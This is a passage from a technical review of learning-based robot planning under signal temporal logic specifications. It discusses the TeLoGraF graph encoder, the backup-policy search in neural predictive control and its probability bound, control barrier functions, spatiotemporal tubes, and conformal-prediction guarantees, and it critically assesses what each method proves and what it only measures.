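A user can give the driving policy new numbers, but a new rule, such as visiting two places in a set order, requires someone to write a new template and train the policy again. Meng and Fan presented TeLoGraF, a model that avoids this restriction by taking the formula itself as input, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

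No large collection of formulas with matching paths existed, so they generated one from four templates:

- **Single goal:** reach one region within a time window, and possibly stay there.
- **Multiple goals:** reach some combination of regions, such as "A, or both B and C".
- **Sequence:** reach several regions in a fixed order.
- **Partial order:** reach some regions only after certain others, with the rest of the order left open.

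Most of the formulas also contain obstacles to avoid. The dataset has 10,000 formulas per template for each of five simulated robots, or 200,000 in total, each with two example paths. The robots are a point that moves freely in a plane, a car with the same equations of motion as in the driving work (the "Dubins car"), a seven-joint arm, and a point and a four-legged "ant" in a maze. For the first three, a gradient-based solver found paths for given formulas. For the mazes, Meng and Fan found a path first and then chose time windows that it satisfied.

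TeLoGraF turns a formula into a graph so that a neural network can process it. Each operator and region becomes a node, and an arrow runs from each part to the operator that contains it. The rule ¬door U key, for example, has "until" at the top, "not" and "key" below it, and "door" below "not". Each node carries eight numbers: its type, the start and end of its time window, the position and size of its region, and a marker for the left side of an "until", where order matters. A graph neural network updates each node four times using the nodes below it, then combines all the nodes into a list of 256 numbers. A flow-matching model generates a path from that list and the robot's starting state.

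Encoding a formula as a graph has an advantage over encoding it as text, because "A or B" and "B or A" produce the same graph. Meng and Fan compared graph-based networks with two text-based ones, a GRU and a transformer. All satisfied close to 100% of the training formulas, but the graph-based networks did better on unseen formulas, especially those with sequences and partial orders. They also did better than the text-based networks when the researchers repeated parts of a formula without changing its meaning, as in "A and B and B". Every network got worse under this test, so the output of each depends partly on how a formula is written.

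### Fast, but weak on unseen formulas

TeLoGraF generates 1,024 paths for each formula, and Meng and Fan base their satisfaction rate only on the path with the highest robustness score. The rate is therefore closer to "scenes solved" in the driving work than to a compliance rate, and it doesn't measure how many of the other 1,023 paths are valid.

On the robot arm, a version with 10 flow steps instead of 100 was 123.6 times faster than a gradient planner based on Dawson and Fan's and 60.7 times faster than the cross-entropy method. It also satisfied more formulas than either. The classical planners perform worst on the arm, which has many joints to coordinate.

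On the Dubins car, TeLoGraF satisfied 97% of the formulas it had trained on and 45% of the unseen ones. For more than half of the unseen formulas, all 1,024 paths failed, even though these formulas came from the same four templates and random generator as the training formulas. Reducing the number of flow steps from 100 to 10 changed neither figure, and reducing it to 2 lowered them to 94% and 34%. The weakness is therefore in what the network has learned about formulas rather than in how finely it follows the flow.

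Most of the networks did well on unseen single-goal formulas. For the other three templates, satisfaction was low on the open-plane point robot, the car and the arm. It was highest in the mazes, which Meng and Fan attribute to the fixed layout limiting the paths a robot can take. In neural predictive control, more training data closed a similar gap between training and new starting states. TeLoGraF already trains on 32,000 formulas per robot, and it is unclear whether more would also help.

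A version of TeLoGraF that uses a diffusion model instead of flow matching satisfied more formulas on the car and the arm, but took longer. Both versions generally did better than CTG, but Meng and Fan had to re-implement CTG for these robots, and they trained it on lists of goals and obstacles without the formula. They do not measure TeLoGraF's diversity, but their plots show the generated paths bunching together as the number of flow steps falls, so the fast version may produce less varied paths.

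Other groups have left the formula out of training and relied on guidance, so a new rule requires no retraining. In *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) guide plans for up to 32 simulated cars at once and redraw any plan that violates its formula up to 40 times. They report success rates of at least 84% with 32 cars. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) guide a robot arm whose policy outputs only actions, using a second network to predict where those actions lead. On one task, carrying a can upright, this cut violations from 84% to 4% of 50 runs.

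## What is proved and what is only measured

The learned controllers' success rates come from simulated runs, and a high rate on test cases does not rule out failure on a new one. A few facts about the controllers have been proved, but only under conditions that limit their use.

### Zero loss covers only the sampled starts

Meng and Fan are right that zero training loss in neural predictive control guarantees that the controller satisfies the formula from every sampled start, because the margin γ = 0.5 is far larger than the smoothing error. The loss cannot have reached zero on their driving task, because the network satisfied the formula on only 95.7% of segments in training. Some of the failing starts may have no solution, for example when a fast car is already very close to the one ahead.

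An extra argument could extend the guarantee to all other starts. Suppose the score changes by at most L when the start moves by one unit, and every allowed start lies within a distance ε of a sampled one. Then every start scores at least 0.5 − Lε, minus the smoothing error, and the formula holds everywhere if Lε is small enough. Meng and Fan do not attempt this, and their samples are probably too sparse for it. The state in the ship-avoidance task has 12 dimensions, so 50,000 samples amount to fewer than three values per dimension. In tasks with jumps, such as driving, there may also be no useful L, because a tiny change in the start can change the score abruptly.

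### Checking a path before the robot follows it

A program can compute the exact score of a predicted path before the robot moves. A positive score means the path satisfies the formula, regardless of how the network produced it, as long as the dynamics model and the forecast of other vehicles' movements are correct.

The check covers only the predicted moments. The diffusion policy for driving predicts a position every half second. A car at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres in that time, so it could clip a parked car between two checked moments. At that speed, a distance margin of more than 2.5 metres at every checked moment would rule this out, because no moment is more than a quarter of a second from a checked one.

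Replanning is another complication because the robot executes only the first command of the path that passed, and the network may fail to find a valid path at the next step. The robot could continue along the old path, but in neural predictive control that path ends after one to five seconds.

A check does not help when the network produces no valid path. In at least 12% of the recorded driving scenes, the optimiser found a valid path and the guided diffusion policy did not.

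### How the backup policy searches

Neural predictive control has a backup policy for such cases. It combines a search over commands with the trained network:

1. The program scores the network's predicted path. If the path violates the formula, the search begins.
2. The program divides the range of commands into L values and tries each of them as the next command.
3. From each resulting state, the network predicts the rest of the path.
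4. The program keeps the complete path with the highest robustness score. If that path satisfies the formula, the robot executes its first command.
5. If it does not, the program looks for paths that satisfy at least the safety part of the formula, such as "always avoid obstacles", and takes the one with the highest score.
6. If no path is safe, the program tries every sequence of two commands, then three, and so on up to the full horizon of T steps.
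7. If that fails too, the robot takes the first command of the path that stays safe the longest.

Meng and Fan prove a theorem (Theorem 1) about the chance that a search over such a grid succeeds. They assume that some command sequence satisfies the formula, and that changing each of its commands by up to δ still gives a valid path. They also assume that each command in this sequence is equally likely to lie anywhere in its allowed range.

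Take a single control with a range of width R. A grid value is close enough to the good command if it lies within δ of it, so each grid value covers an interval of width 2δ. Leaving out the two values at the ends, the grid covers at least 2(L − 2)δ of the range, unless the intervals already cover all of it. The search has to succeed at all T steps, which gives

probability of success ≥ (min{1, 2(L − 2)δ / R})^T

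With several controls, the fraction becomes a product of one fraction per control. The theorem gives this value as the exact probability, but the proof establishes only a lower bound. Raising the fraction to the power T also requires the good commands at different steps to be independent, which is unrealistic because a car that has to brake usually brakes for several steps in a row.

For a control that ranges from −1 to 1, with δ = 0.1 and 10 steps, the bound works out as follows.

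| Grid values L | Covered share of the range | Bound over 10 steps | Sequences in the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | about 0.1% | 282 million |
| 12 | 1 | 100% | 62 billion |

If a solution with that margin exists, a grid with 12 values per control is guaranteed to contain a good command sequence, without any assumption about how the good commands are distributed. But over 10 steps, the shortest horizon in the experiments, the grid contains 62 billion sequences for one control, far too many to try while a robot is moving. For a ship with two controls, it would contain about 4 × 10²¹.

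The search must usually have stopped much earlier in the experiments, since the controller with its backup still ran faster than the cross-entropy method. A safe path is enough to end the search, so the theorem applies only to the safety part of the formula. The search can end with a path that avoids every obstacle but misses the goal, even if longer command sequences would have achieved both. Meng and Fan's claim that the backup policy "guarantees the basic safety" is too strong, because if the search reaches the last step, the robot follows a path that breaks a safety rule later on.

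### The shifted obstacle

The best evidence for the backup policy is a test on the ship-tracking task. In training, the obstacles were always on the river's centreline. For the test, Meng and Fan moved the first obstacle off the centreline and made the second one larger than any in training.

| Controller | Safety rate | Segments that satisfied the formula |
|---|---|---|
| network alone | 6% | 54% |
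| network with backup policy | 100% | 85% |

Without the backup, most ships hit the first obstacle. More than half of the segments still satisfied the formula, presumably because a ship has many harmless segments before it crashes.

The 100% safety rate was measured on a limited number of runs, and even 100 safe runs out of 100 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The test changed only the obstacles, and the program was given their exact positions and sizes. The situation was new to the network, but the equations the backup policy used to predict paths were still correct. A ship that responds to its rudder differently from the model would be a harder test, because the policy would check the wrong paths.

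### Acknowledged limitations

All four papers acknowledge that the methods lack general guarantees. For neural predictive control, Meng and Fan note that training can get stuck at a poor solution, that the smooth score is only approximate and that the network may generalise badly to new states. They want a faster and more robust backup policy. They also consider listing every obstacle in the state inefficient when obstacles are complex or moving.

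Meng and Fan list "lack of guarantees" among the limitations of their driving work. Guidance does not provide a guarantee, because following the gradient of the score can still produce a path that violates the formula.

Meng and Fan say that TeLoGraF is neither sound nor complete. A sound planner returns only paths that satisfy the formula, and a complete one finds a path whenever one exists. Checking each path exactly would make TeLoGraF sound, if the model is right, but would not help with the many unseen formulas for which every generated path fails. Meng and Fan suggest refining the paths with classical planners. In their impact statement, they warn that a fully autonomous robot using TeLoGraF could behave unsafely, and that deployment therefore requires a safety filter or a backup policy, neither of which TeLoGraF had when tested.

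Meng and Fan argue on theoretical grounds that TeLoGraF's encoder, a graph neural network, can tell any two formulas apart if their trees differ, because the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a standard test for comparing graphs, always separates different trees. But according to the result they cite, such networks are at most as powerful as the test, and match it only if they lose no information when combining nodes. TeLoGraF's layers take a kind of average, which can lose some. Telling two formulas apart is also much easier than solving them, as the gap in performance between training and unseen formulas shows.

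Meng and colleagues acknowledge that TGPO is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy. They tested formulas with up to five open times and do not know how well the method would work with more. Receiving the bonus for a subgoal also does not prove that the robot has completed it. When a robot has to stay in a region, the progress flag checks only the first and last moments of the stay, so a robot that leaves and comes back can still receive the bonus. The robustness score at the end of the path does reflect the robot's absence.

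### Barrier functions and tubes

Other groups require a guarantee and accept restrictions on the robot or the task to get it. Mixed-integer planners, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, guarantee that the path they return satisfies the task if the robot can track it closely enough, but solving time can grow exponentially.

A control barrier function b(t, x) instead defines a safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero on the edge. The controller may use only commands that keep b from falling faster than a limit, which shrinks to zero as the robot approaches the edge. A robot that starts inside the region then stays inside, provided that such a command always exists.

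For a timed task, the region has to move. Suppose the line robot moves continuously from x = 0 and has to reach x ≥ 2.5 within 3 seconds. The function b = x − (t − 0.5) starts at 0.5, and at t = 3 it is positive only if x is greater than 2.5. Keeping b positive therefore gets the robot to its goal in time, as long as the robot can move at a speed of at least 1 when it reaches the edge of the region. The method needs known equations of motion. Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025) point out in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* that earlier versions cover only part of STL and struggle with nested temporal operators.

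A spatiotemporal tube bounds the robot from all sides. For the line robot, which must also keep x ≤ 3, the tube could run from t − 0.5 up to 3. Every path inside it satisfies the formula. In *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes*, Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025) use an optimiser to choose the tube's edges and test the tube at grid points spaced ε apart. They then extend the result to the points in between, using the kind of argument that neural predictive control lacks. If η is the worst value on the grid, where negative means satisfied, and L limits how fast the value can change, the tube is valid when η + Lε ≤ 0. In one example, a wheeled robot had to shuttle between two regions, avoid two obstacles and finish at a goal. There, η = −0.12, L = 0.88 and ε = 0.1, so η + Lε = −0.032.

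The controller needs no model of the robot. It pushes the robot back toward the middle of the tube, and pushes harder near the edge. By the controller's formula, the push is about 180 times as strong 99% of the way to the edge as it is halfway there, and it has no upper limit. Real motors have a limit, so the guarantee fails if the robot needs more force than they can supply. The robot must also start inside the tube and have as many independent controls as state variables, which rules out an ordinary car.

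Das and colleagues compared the time needed to compute the commands, in seconds.

| Task | Tubes | Mixed-integer | Barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-dimensional, full formula | 0.019 | 271.8 | not possible |
| two-dimensional, simplified | 0.022 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| spacecraft, full formula | 0.038 | 7,938 | not possible |
| spacecraft, simplified | 0.033 | 200.5 | 80.3 |

The times for tubes appear to leave out building the tube, which took 0.91 seconds for the spacecraft and about a minute for the wheeled robot. Even so, the advantage on the spacecraft task is very large.

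In October 2025, Das and colleagues turned a tube with a round cross-section into a barrier function, which extends barrier functions to all of STL. They tested this on a two-wheeled robot and a quadrotor. The guarantee applies to any controller that keeps the robot inside the tube, but whether such a controller exists depends on the robot.

The conditions they check also look too weak to prove their conclusion. They test only paths that keep the same relative position in the tube, but the conclusion covers every path inside it. For the formula "always x ≥ −0.1, or always x ≤ 0.1" and a tube from −1 to 1, a path that stays at one position scores at least 0.1, but a path that crosses from −1 to 1 scores −0.9. The line robot's tube avoids this problem because its whole cross-section lies in the goal region at t = 3.

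### Guarantees with a stated probability

None of these methods handles people or vehicles whose movements the robot can only predict. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do so in *Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction*, and guarantee that the robot satisfies its formula with at least a chosen probability. They forecast the other agents' movements with a neural network and use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to measure how reliable the forecasts are.

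They run the forecaster on recorded movements kept out of training and note the largest error in each recording, scaled so that distant forecasts do not dominate. With 500 recordings and a target of 85%, they take the 426th smallest of these errors. A new movement stays within that error of its forecast with probability at least 85%. A mixed-integer solver then looks for commands that satisfy the formula wherever the other agents are within those limits.

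In one test, a robot had to follow a leader past obstacles and finish in a set region. It succeeded in all 1,000 runs, well above the 85% target, probably because planning for the worst case is cautious. With replanning, the computation took 14.8 seconds for a task of 20 one-second steps, just fast enough on average to keep pace with the task. In a heating task, replanning raised the success rate from 95.5% to 98.7%.

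The guarantee assumes that the recordings are independent and typical of what the robot will meet, that a solution exists at the start, and that the robot's behaviour does not influence the other agents. The last assumption fits poorly when a car joins a busy roundabout, because other drivers react to it. The guarantee is an average over situations, so the failure rate could be higher in an unusual one. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 recordings, and guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million needs about a million. *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses the same method to give probabilistic guarantees for cooperating agents whose motion is partly random.

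### Verifying a trained network

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes an approach that could turn results on samples into proof. A neural network learns a certificate from sampled behaviour. The certificate is a function whose properties, if they hold everywhere, imply that the system meets its specification. An SMT solver, which decides whether logical statements about numbers can be true, then checks those properties against the full model. The method can also produce a controller together with its certificate.

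Abate covers temporal specifications in general, not just STL. For neural predictive control, such a proof would have to cover every allowed starting state, including those not sampled in training. The solver would have to handle a three-layer network with 256 units per layer, the equations of motion and the timers together.
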